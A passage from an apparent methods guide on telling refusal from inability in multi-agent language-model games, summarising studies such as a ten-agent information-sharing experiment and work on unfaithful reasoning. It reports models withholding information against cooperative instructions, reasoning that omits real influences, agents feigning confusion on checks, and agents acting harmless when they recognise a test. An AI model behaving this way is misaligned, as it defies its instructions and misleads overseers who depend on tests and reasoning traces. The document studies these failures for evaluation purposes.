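| Compare every recorded move with the raw reply | Counting a software default as a choice | Partners' reactions to the default, and faults in the later analysis |
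| Give the whole task to one agent | Taking a lack of skill for a failure to cooperate | The cost of dividing information between agents |
| Vary who gains from an error | Excusing deliberate obstruction | An agent that spreads its "errors" evenly |

Experimenters should check the raw replies first, because a parser can fill in answers to comprehension questions just as it fills in moves. The software should record an empty reply as missing, never as a move. They can then raise the token limit and run the game again.

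One comprehension question isn't enough to show that an agent understands a game. If the game has four different payoffs, an agent that guesses has a 25% chance of naming the right payoff for a single outcome, but only a 1 in 24 chance of matching all four payoffs to their outcomes. An agent that wants to hide a refusal could still answer wrongly on purpose, so the experimenter should also ask the questions when the agent has nothing to gain from seeming confused.

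Asking GPT-4 for a prediction changed how it played, so a question asked mid-game can correct the fault the experimenter is trying to measure. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and continuing the game in the original.

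## Automating one side of an exchange to separate refusal from inability

An agent that fails to help its partner may be refusing, or it may be unable to manage everything the job involves. An experimenter can often tell these apart by handing part of the interaction to a program that reliably does it well. If the breakdown disappears, the fault was in the part the program took over; otherwise, it is probably in the part the agent still controls.

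Suppose two agents need files from each other. Each asks for 90% of the files it needs and answers 30% of the requests it gets, so 27% of the files arrive. If a program does all the asking, 30% arrive, and if a program does all the answering, 90% arrive. The agents can evidently ask, but they mostly don't answer. Multiplying the two results (0.3 × 0.9) gives the original 27%, as expected when asking and answering don't affect each other.

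This reasoning depends on the agent doing its remaining job as it did before. But a program that makes requests perfectly may also make them far more often, and an agent that could handle ten requests may not be able to handle fifty.

### Ten agents that can help for free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) applied this control to language models. Ten copies of one model play workers at a company for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with different ones. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows which agent holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Each submitted task earns the agent $10,000 and is replaced by a new one.

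An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, and its earnings don't change. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue, so an agent that followed its instructions would send whatever the others asked for. A selfish agent would gain nothing directly by refusing, but even very slight spite would be enough to make an agent withhold pieces.

With perfect play, a task takes two rounds, one to request and receive the pieces and one to submit the result. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that played this way averaged 204, slightly above this estimate because copies of the pieces spread through the group.

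Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times in each condition. In one, software requested every missing piece in every round from every agent that held it, and the models decided whether to send it. In another, software truthfully answered every request, and the models decided what to ask for. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of 204.

| Model | No automation | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
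|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability. It did well when software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself, even though every request got an answer. Without automation, it answered only 65.9% of requests, which might have looked like reluctance, but it answered 93.8% when software made its requests.

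The model o3 showed the opposite pattern. It completed nearly all the tasks when software answered requests, but very few when it had to answer them itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they withhold information, since all three did well when software sent it for them.

Despite the paper's title, the results don't show that more capable models cooperate less. The correlation between performance without automation and a common rating of general ability was 0.16. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

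### When perfect requests made a model worse

When software made the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% and GPT-5-mini's from 38.6% to 18.6%, even though perfect requests should never reduce the number of finished tasks if nothing else changes. For each of the other six models, multiplying the two automated scores, as in the example with the files, comes within ten percentage points of the unautomated score. For o3 it gives 14%, close to the actual 16.9%. For o3-mini it gives 16%, far below the actual 50.4%, so having software make the requests probably changed how o3-mini did the rest of its job.

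One possible change is its workload. The published averages imply roughly 450 messages per run for o3-mini without automation and about 820 when software made the requests. It answered 94.6% of requests in the first case and 76.5% in the second. (A separate comparison of episode lengths gives 70.5% for what seem to be the same unautomated runs. If that figure is right, o3-mini didn't become less responsive at all.)

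Refusing about a quarter of requests doesn't seem enough to explain such a low score. Suppose each of a task's four pieces has a 76.5% chance of arriving in each round. The last piece then arrives after 1.9 rounds on average instead of one, so the task takes 2.9 rounds instead of two, and the group should still complete about 68% of the ceiling. Output could be much lower if agents kept refusing the same few pieces, but the published averages don't show whether they did.

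Agents had to submit their own tasks in both automated conditions, so a shortfall when software made the requests doesn't necessarily come from withholding. In that condition, o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks it was ready to submit, and o3-mini 60.7%. Both submitted 100% when software answered the requests. The lower figures probably count a ready task again in every round it waits, because ten agents with two tasks each at a time can leave at most 20 unsubmitted.

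An agent that doesn't submit its own finished task gives up money without hurting anyone it might want to hurt, so neither selfishness nor spite explains the failure. Even a task containing a false value would have earned half the usual amount. Both models knew how to submit, so they more likely lost track of their own work while dealing with everyone else's requests.

This interpretation is based on the published tables, and Yadav and colleagues didn't test it. A further condition could test it by having software make the requests and submit the finished tasks, so that the agents only have to send what is requested. The experimenter could then vary how many agents receive each request. If o3-mini shares when it gets a few requests but not when it gets many, it is overloaded. If it withholds even with only a few, unwillingness becomes more likely.

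### Bargaining with something the sender keeps

Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the agents' written "private thoughts" for signs of deliberate withholding. They counted a thought as "hard defection" if it contained certain phrases about withholding, using information as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Waiting for a reply didn't count. By this measure, 39.3% of o3's thoughts showed hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

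The figure for o3-mini was only 0.1%, although Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling. The runs behind that figure averaged 27.2 tasks, compared with 102.8 in the main test. In those runs, o3-mini did very badly but hardly ever wrote about withholding, which fits overload better than refusal.

If o3's thoughts reflect how it decided, they suggest that it withheld information on purpose, but not that it wanted the others to do badly. It treated information as something to trade. One of its thoughts reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." This would make sense if a sender lost what it sent, but o3 would have kept the information after sending it.

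The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. They tell agents to "transfer" information and don't mention that the sender keeps a copy, though an agent could have seen that it does from its own list of pieces. Each piece also comes with a number labelled "value", which is part of the information and has no effect on what a task pays. In another thought, o3 called a piece with a value of 100 a great bargaining chip. Agents also see a "Revenue Board" listing every agent's earnings in dollars, although Yadav and colleagues describe the environment as having no financial framing.

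To test whether o3 misunderstood the game, an experimenter could tell it that senders keep their copies and that the numbers aren't prices, without changing the payoffs or telling it what to do. If o3 then shares freely, its withholding was a competence failure. If it answers questions about the rules correctly but still withholds, misunderstanding them wasn't the reason.

Even an agent that understands the rules may withhold because it expects the others to. Ten copies of o3 that each wait to receive something before sending will all wait, like the two self-driving cars that each waited for the other to go first. To check for this, the experimenter could put one o3 agent in a group with nine programs that always send what it asks for. The agent should then start sharing if it was only waiting for the others, but not if it is determined to withhold.

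### Three remedies and what they changed

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the original game, without automating anything:

- Explicit steps told agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- A bonus paid $1,000 for each piece an agent sent.
- Limited visibility hid the revenue board, the public messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts.

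The table shows the average number of tasks completed for five of the models. Of the other three, DeepSeek-R1 gained most from the explicit steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already did well and gained little from any of the changes.

| Model | Original game | Explicit steps | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
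| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |

If the diagnoses were right, unwilling models should have gained most from the bonus and less able ones from the explicit steps. Only o3, of the eight models, gained more from the bonus than from the steps. Yadav and colleagues classed GPT-5-mini as unwilling after the automation test, but it nearly doubled its output with the steps, and they then describe it as limited by competence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which struggled to make its own requests, gained only 21% from being told to request everything it needed.

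The steps don't separate the two causes well because they tell an agent to send, as well as how to request and submit. GPT-5-mini may have needed help with its own tasks, or it may not have understood "cooperate" to mean sending everything others asked for. Giving each of the three instructions to a separate group would distinguish these possibilities. If the instruction to send produces most of the gain, the problem was in sharing, though the model may have been unsure what to do rather than unwilling to do it.

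The bonus may also have done more than make o3 willing to help. The share of requests o3 answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. The bonus paid nothing for submitting tasks. Perhaps o3 stopped negotiating once sending earned money, and so had more attention left for its own tasks. An agent that had been negotiating by mistake would respond to the bonus in the same way as one that had been reluctant to help.

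### Scripted partners

Replacing a partner with a program is a simpler version of the same control. Every model then faces the same behaviour, so differences between models can't come from how well their partners played. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that took turns and with one that defected only once.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses scripted partners on a larger scale, with 25 models and 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models played against 13 programs, including one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and tit-for-tat, which copied the model's last move. Varying the partner shows whether a model responds to what its partner does. Across all partners and ten games about cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had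 defected. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.1% and 1.0%, so a more cooperative partner would hardly have increased its cooperation.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Neither spite nor self-interest convincingly explains why it would reward defection, so an experimenter should first check whether the model mixed up the options or the players.

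The last round of a repeated game also helps separate refusal from inability, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth. It was able to cooperate, so its defection looks deliberate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. It may have been willing to give up points, or it may not have worked out that defecting was safe at the end.

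Scripting the partner removes only the partner's actual mistakes and hostility. The model may still treat defection as a risk unless it gets a credible guarantee, as in the Stag Hunt, or enough rounds to learn how the partner plays.

### Similar skill and different cooperation

The same 25-model study found that models from different companies perform similarly in competitive and coordination games but differ greatly in how often they cooperate. The standard deviation was 6% of the mean for coordination scores and 11% for a measure of how many steps ahead models reason. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

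Opus played only against programs, usually once in each pairing, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. This difference probably explains little of the gap between them, because GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even after its partner had, and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time against the same mix of partners as GPT-5 Nano.

The study calls the provider the dominant predictor of cooperation, but models from the same company also vary widely. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% across OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. In the published averages, differences between the seven companies account for about 40% of the variation between models. Random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so knowing which company made a model is a weak guide to how it will behave.

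The results give some support for measuring competence and willingness separately. If cooperation followed from skill, models with similar skill should cooperate at similar rates. But the skill scores come from other games, and a model that bids well in auctions may still misread a Prisoner's Dilemma. The coordination score also includes matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by differing. Two skilled players match half the time in that game, so similar scores don't necessarily mean similar ability to coordinate. A better comparison would first test whether each model understands the Prisoner's Dilemma, then measure cooperation among the models that passed.

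An agent's willingness to help may also depend on what it gives up by helping. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 28.5% of the time in the ten cooperation games, most of which reward a player for defecting or free-riding. In the information-sharing game, where it gave up nothing by helping, it answered 93.8% of the requests that software made. To find out whether an agent refused to help, an experimenter therefore has to test it in a setting where helping requires the same sacrifice as in the original breakdown.

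## Attributing a breakdown by combining tests and transcripts

After a breakdown, several causes usually fit the record, so an investigator has to decide what to test. For each cause, the table lists the trace it tends to leave, the change that should stop the breakdown if it was responsible, and the explanation most easily confused with it.

| Cause | Typical trace | Change that should stop it | Closest look-alike |
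|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible conventions | Agents do well with familiar partners and badly with strangers | Tell one agent which convention the other follows | Hostility towards outsiders |
| Failure of salience | Choices scatter or split into groups, though the options pay the same | Make one option stand out | Insisting on different favourites |
| Mistrust | Agents take a safe option or strike first, though all prefer a joint outcome | Guarantee that the partner will cooperate | Dislike of risk |
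| Incompatible demands | Talks fail, though some deals would have suited everyone | Tell one side what the other will demand | Refusal to settle at all |
| Private information | One side demands too much, and an opponent with less to lose than expected fights | Let both sides verify each other's costs and strength | Overconfidence |
| Inability to commit | One side attacks before its rival grows stronger, though both know the facts | Enforce agreements about the future | Aggression for gain |
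| Hostility | An agent gives up points to make another lose more | Change its goals, or raise the penalty for harm | Punishment |
| Competence failure | An agent misses points it could have had, and gains nothing by it | Correct its understanding, or give the difficult step to software | Refusal to help |
| Recording error | Recorded moves don't match the raw replies | Fix the software and run the game again | Deliberate defection |

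Some of these changes stop more than one kind of breakdown. For example, telling one agent what the other is about to do should fix a clash of conventions, a failure of salience or a pair of incompatible demands. If it works, an investigator still has to find out which of the three caused the breakdown.

### Telling a driver what the other will do

Suppose two agents have crashed in the Chicken game from the first section. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The experimenter replaces one driver with a program that always dares, and tells the other driver about the change.

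An ordinary driver, which cares only about its own points, now does best to swerve. A spiteful driver still dares if *s*, the value it puts on each point its partner loses, is above 1/4.

Announcing that the partner will swerve would be useless, because both kinds of driver would then dare.

A driver that swerves when told its partner will dare probably crashed because it expected its partner to swerve. It may still be mildly spiteful, since the test detects only spite above 1/4. The partner needs its own test, because the two may have dared for different reasons.

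A driver that dares again is harder to interpret. It may be spiteful, have misread what a crash is worth, or not believe the announcement. An ordinary driver doesn't have to believe the announcement completely, since it should swerve once it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to dare. The driver should also know that there is only one round. Otherwise it may accept a crash in the hope of teaching its partner to give way later, which is neither spite nor a mistake.

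Asking each driver beforehand how likely the other is to swerve would show whether a wrong forecast could explain the crash. Raising the payoff for swerving alone from 1 to 2 would give a better idea of how spiteful a driver is, because only drivers with *s* above 1/2 should still dare.

The announcement should be the only thing that changes between the two games. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an argument by Ao and colleagues that most comparisons of multi-agent systems change more than one thing at once. If one system coordinates differently and also has more information, nobody can tell which difference improved its results. Similarly, if the new prompt announces the partner's choice and also explains the payoffs better, a driver that swerves might have done so with the explanation alone. Running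 the new prompt without the announcement would settle this.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov followed the rule themselves when they compared five ways of organising agents that forecast 100 real events, using the same model, tools and prompt template throughout. None of the differences between pairs of systems remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, so even a well-controlled comparison needs enough runs. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* suggests that this might mean about 150 runs per pairing. In its five games, which include Chicken, the share of differences between models that its statistical test could detect levelled off only after about that many.

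### A worked update

Test results rarely rule out a cause, but they can change how likely it is. Suppose an investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a driver miscoordinated, 0.3 that it misunderstood the game and 0.2 that it was hostile. The driver then hears that its partner will dare, and dares again. Later it passes a comprehension check, which asks for the payoff of each outcome. The starting probabilities and the chances in the table are invented to show the method.

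| | Miscoordination | Competence failure | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of daring again | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Probability after it dares again | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Chance of passing the check | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Probability after it passes | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

To update the probability of each cause, the investigator multiplies it by the chance of the observed result under that cause, then divides by the sum of the products. After the driver dares again, the products are 0.05, 0.21 and 0.19. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives 0.11, 0.47 and 0.42.

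Neither result would have been enough alone. Daring again makes miscoordination unlikely but does little to distinguish a confused driver from a hostile one, which the comprehension check does. If the driver had swerved instead, the probabilities would have become 0.82 for miscoordination, 0.16 for confusion and 0.02 for hostility, and the investigator could have largely ruled out hostility.

The final probability of 0.66 depends heavily on the inputs. There is little published evidence of language models acting spitefully without being instructed to, so a starting probability of 0.2 for hostility may be too high. If it were 0.02, and the other two causes kept the same proportion to each other, the same results would put the probability of hostility at only 0.14.

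The result also depends on whether drivers believe the announcement. The 0.1 in the table allows for a few miscoordinating drivers that don't. If half of them disbelieve it, miscoordination ends at 0.51 and hostility at 0.39, which reverses the conclusion. An experimenter can reduce disbelief by letting the driver watch the program dare several times against someone else.

Experimenters could estimate these chances by giving some agents a misprinted payoff table, instructing others to be spiteful, and counting how often each group dares after the announcement. An agent instructed to be spiteful may not behave like one that learned spite in training, but the counts would still be better than a guess.

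The calculation also assumes the list of causes is complete. A driver with a fixed habit of choosing "dare" would dare again, pass the check, and be listed in the table as hostile.

### Labelling logs after an incident

After a real incident, an investigator may be unable to run any of these tests, because the other agent may belong to another company or its developer may have updated it since. Often only the logs remain, and researchers have developed several schemes for labelling the failures recorded in them.

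MAST, a widely cited scheme that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has 14 types of failure in three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Six experts took part in the labelling. Cemri and colleagues developed the categories by repeatedly measuring how well annotators agreed, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. New annotators working on different logs might agree less, because the categories were developed using these same measurements.

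In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates in which several models discussed a question over more than one round. Three people labelled each debate in a set of 200. Agreement between annotators, measured as the number of labels they had in common divided by the number that any of them used, was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific ones. Automatic labels matched the final human ones well, scoring 0.91 and 0.84 respectively, where 1 is perfect.

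People agree less easily on who caused a failure and when. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read complete logs and picked out the agent mainly responsible and the step where the failure began. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to kappa. The final labels look more certain because the annotators then talked through the doubtful cases until they reached a consistent standard.

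Language models used as judges can disagree too. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three of them the same final responses and correct answers, and they sometimes gave different reasons for the same failure. These judges saw only the outcome, so this is weak evidence about judges that read the whole log.

Annotators who agree closely may still have missed the cause, because they can all make the same mistake. Errors are also common in successful debates. When Pitre and colleagues had 500 of them labelled without revealing the outcome, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so finding one in a failed debate does little to explain the failure. Sticking to a wrong view of the question was more informative, since it appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

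Labels can even mislead an investigator about the remedy. When Pitre and colleagues compared systems on the same questions, letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made premature agreement less common overall. Yet errors in reaching agreement, such as agreeing too early, made up a larger share of the failed debates in systems with tools, so an investigator who looked only at failures might conclude that tools make agents agree too hastily.

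Both findings can be true. Suppose 75 of 100 debates fail without the evidence, and 60 of those failures involve premature agreement. With the evidence, 36 of 100 fail, and 31 of those involve premature agreement. Premature agreement then rises from 80% to 86% of failures, although the number of such cases falls by almost half. Pitre and colleagues warn against treating their labels as single causal explanations.

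The biggest gap in these schemes is that they don't capture motive. MAST, for example, has a label for ignoring another agent's input, which is probably an oversight if the two agents have the same employer but may be a refusal if they work for rival companies. The log can look the same in both cases. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that serve different people or organisations and keep their own private records. It finds that some MAST labels change meaning once the annotator asks whose interests an agent was meant to serve, and that some failures in this setting have no MAST label.

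Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that the work on MAST traces 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying models. In most systems of this kind, all the agents work on one task for one user, so hostility was never a likely explanation. The percentage is therefore not evidence that most failures between agents with competing interests are innocent.

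The order of events in a log can be more informative than the totals. Two drivers may each dare in half of their rounds, even though one alternates and the other copies its partner's last move. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of rock-paper-scissors games and asked them to identify each player's strategy and continue the game. In 41.8% of the 282 cases where a model identified the wrong strategy, its continuation still matched the true player's mix of moves to within about two percentage points.

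The records contained enough information to do better. A simple statistical method identified every player correctly by choosing, from a fixed list of strategies, the one that made the record most likely. The language models didn't improve when the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, and they often got worse. An investigator who asks a model to explain a long log should therefore check its answer against a calculation like this one.

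### Whether stated reasoning gives the cause

Some logs include the agent's written reasoning, but this may not reveal its motive, because a model can leave out what actually influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These figures are only a rough guide, because both models are now old and being influenced by a hint in an exam question is different from having a motive to harm a partner.

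A transcript that doesn't mention spite may be only weak evidence that the agent didn't act from spite. Suppose an investigator thinks it 50% likely that an agent acted from spite, that a spiteful agent would mention spite in its reasoning 25% of the time, and that other agents never would. If the reasoning doesn't mention spite, the probability should fall only to 43%.

Two results from 2026 also show a gap between what models write and what they do. As the section on messages described, most models that departed from an announcement usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking it. Wang and colleagues found that a model can name a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. When GPT-5-mini had identified a player's strategy and only had to give that player's next move, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 97% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The models were imitating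 someone else in this task, so it doesn't directly test whether they can explain their own choices, but it does show that a model can fail to act on a correct description without any deceit.

An explicit statement is more useful than none, especially if it suggests something to test. Suppose a driver wrote "the other car will probably swerve" before it dared. The investigator can tell it that the other car will dare. If it then swerves, the reason it gave was probably the real one. If it dares again, something else was enough to make it dare. If the model can continue from edited text, the investigator can also change that sentence in its reasoning and see whether the choice changes.

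### Scores that name a trait

Researchers sometimes name a behaviour after a trait without asking what caused it. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* measures a model's "risk appetite" in Chicken by how often it dares. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions of the same model never did.

The 8B model may have liked risk, but it may also have expected its opponents to swerve, misread the payoff for a crash, valued its opponents' losses or preferred the word "dare". Each match lasted one round, so the models could not judge an opponent by its earlier behaviour.

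The scores count against the explanation that the 8B model dared in Chicken because it knew how its opponents played and wanted the highest average score. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 69.6, while the two versions that never dared averaged over 87, so daring was a poor choice against these opponents.

The same paper also uses "risk appetite" for how often a model hunts stag in the Stag Hunt. It then summarises how its ten models differ along two main dimensions. The two risk scores point in opposite directions on both dimensions, which suggests that they measure different traits.

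Optimism about partners doesn't explain the pattern either, since an optimist would dare in Chicken and hunt stag in the Stag Hunt. Spite would explain it, because a spiteful agent dares in Chicken and hunts hare in the Stag Hunt. A habit of choosing whichever option sounds more competitive would also explain it, and the paper interprets the first dimension as competitiveness. With only ten models, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

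Anyone who used the score to measure risk appetite when choosing a model for negotiations might pick one that had misread the game. Calling the score a "dare rate" would avoid this problem.

### When behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a limit on what behavioural tests can show, however many are run. They describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices, the only part an observer sees.

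For any pattern of choices and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that pattern will do. Consider a driver that swerves when its partner will dare and dares when its partner will swerve. At least three descriptions fit it:

- It wants points and chooses well.
- It wants to lose points and always picks the option that is worst for that aim.
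- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

These descriptions predict the same choice in every possible test, so more tests can't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, assuming a reasonable programming language. A program for the second driver needs only two more minus signs than a program for the first, one to reverse what the driver wants and one to reverse how it chooses. They also conjecture, with supporting evidence, that the third description may be simpler than the truth, because a realistic account of a person's goals has to include all their biases.

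The same problem arises with explanations more believable than a driver that wants to lose and fails every time. One driver might have *s* = 0.3, while another has no spite but thinks a crash is worth 1.2 points. When told that the partner will dare, the first swerves only if swerving alone pays more than 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points, and so does the second. The experimenter can't tell them apart by changing that payoff, no matter how many times.

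Changing the partner's payoff does separate the spiteful driver from the confused one. If a partner that dares alone gets 2 points instead of 4, swerving becomes worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the spiteful driver, which now swerves. The confused driver still expects 1.2 from a crash and dares. This test works only if the investigator assumes that the confused driver misread its own payoff and not its partner's, which the driver's choices alone can't confirm.

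A common assumption of this kind is noisy rationality, which means that an agent makes random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. In the usual version, the odds of choosing the better of two options are e^(β*d*), where *d* is how much better it is and β measures how reliably the agent chooses. A driver gains *d* = 1 − 4*s* by swerving when told that the partner will dare, and *d* = (4 − *s*) − (3 − 3*s*) = 1 + 2*s* by daring when told that the partner will swerve.

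Suppose a driver swerves 77% of the time after the first announcement and dares 92% of the time after the second. The logarithms of the odds are 1.2 and 2.4, so

β(1 − 4*s*) = 1.2 and β(1 + 2*s*) = 2.4,

which gives *s* = 0.1 and β = 2. The second announcement, which was useless for drivers that never err, is now needed to separate spite from carelessness.

This answer could be wrong if the assumption is. Suppose a driver has β = 2 and no spite, but has a habit of choosing "dare" that adds 2/3 to its log-odds of daring. It would swerve 79% of the time after the first announcement and dare 94% of the time after the second. The same equations would again give *s* = 0.1, even though this driver has no spite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that noisy rationality fails when an agent's mistakes are systematic. Here, giving the options neutral names might expose the habit.

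Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and estimated them together with the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary additions "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's motives because they share many of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two investigators may therefore read the same log and disagree about whether a late delivery was in bad faith.

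Investigators of AI agents may also have evidence beyond behaviour, such as the agent's instructions and what its training rewarded, although the agent may have learned something else. A comprehension check has the same limit as other behavioural evidence, because the answers are behaviour too, and they are informative only if the agent is trying to answer correctly.

### Mixed causes and tests that agents recognise

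The worked update assumed that each crash had one cause. Suppose a driver has *s* = 0.3 and has also misread the payoff for a crash as 2 points. Correcting the payoff doesn't stop the driver from daring, because it is spiteful enough to dare anyway. Removing the spite doesn't stop it either, because it still thinks a crash has a higher payoff than being the only one to swerve. An investigator who tried one change at a time might conclude that neither cause mattered.

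The opposite can happen when a crash needs two causes together, as when a driver half expects its partner to swerve but goes straight only because it is also mildly spiteful. Removing either cause prevents the crash, so each test seems to identify the whole cause. To detect both patterns, the experimenter has to run four versions of the game, with neither change, each change alone, and both. With five suspected causes there are 32 versions, so investigators usually have to choose which combinations to try.

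Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. GPT-4o attacked far less often in the survival simulation when the prompt described the situation as a game, so the apparent setting can change an agent's choice even when the rules stay the same. A hostile agent could swerve to look harmless. If only 30% of hostile drivers dared after the announcement instead of 95%, a driver that swerved would still be hostile with probability 0.21, which is close to the starting probability, and the investigator would have learned almost nothing about hostility from the test.

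Telling an agent what its partner will do may reveal that it is being tested, because real partners seldom guarantee their actions. Logs from ordinary use can help, since they may include encounters in which one agent could see that the other had already committed to an action. For example, a delivery robot may have met another that was already halfway through a narrow passage. If it gave way in such cases but collided when it couldn't see the other robot coming, the collisions probably came from a wrong expectation about what the other robot would do, and neither robot had reason to think it was being tested.
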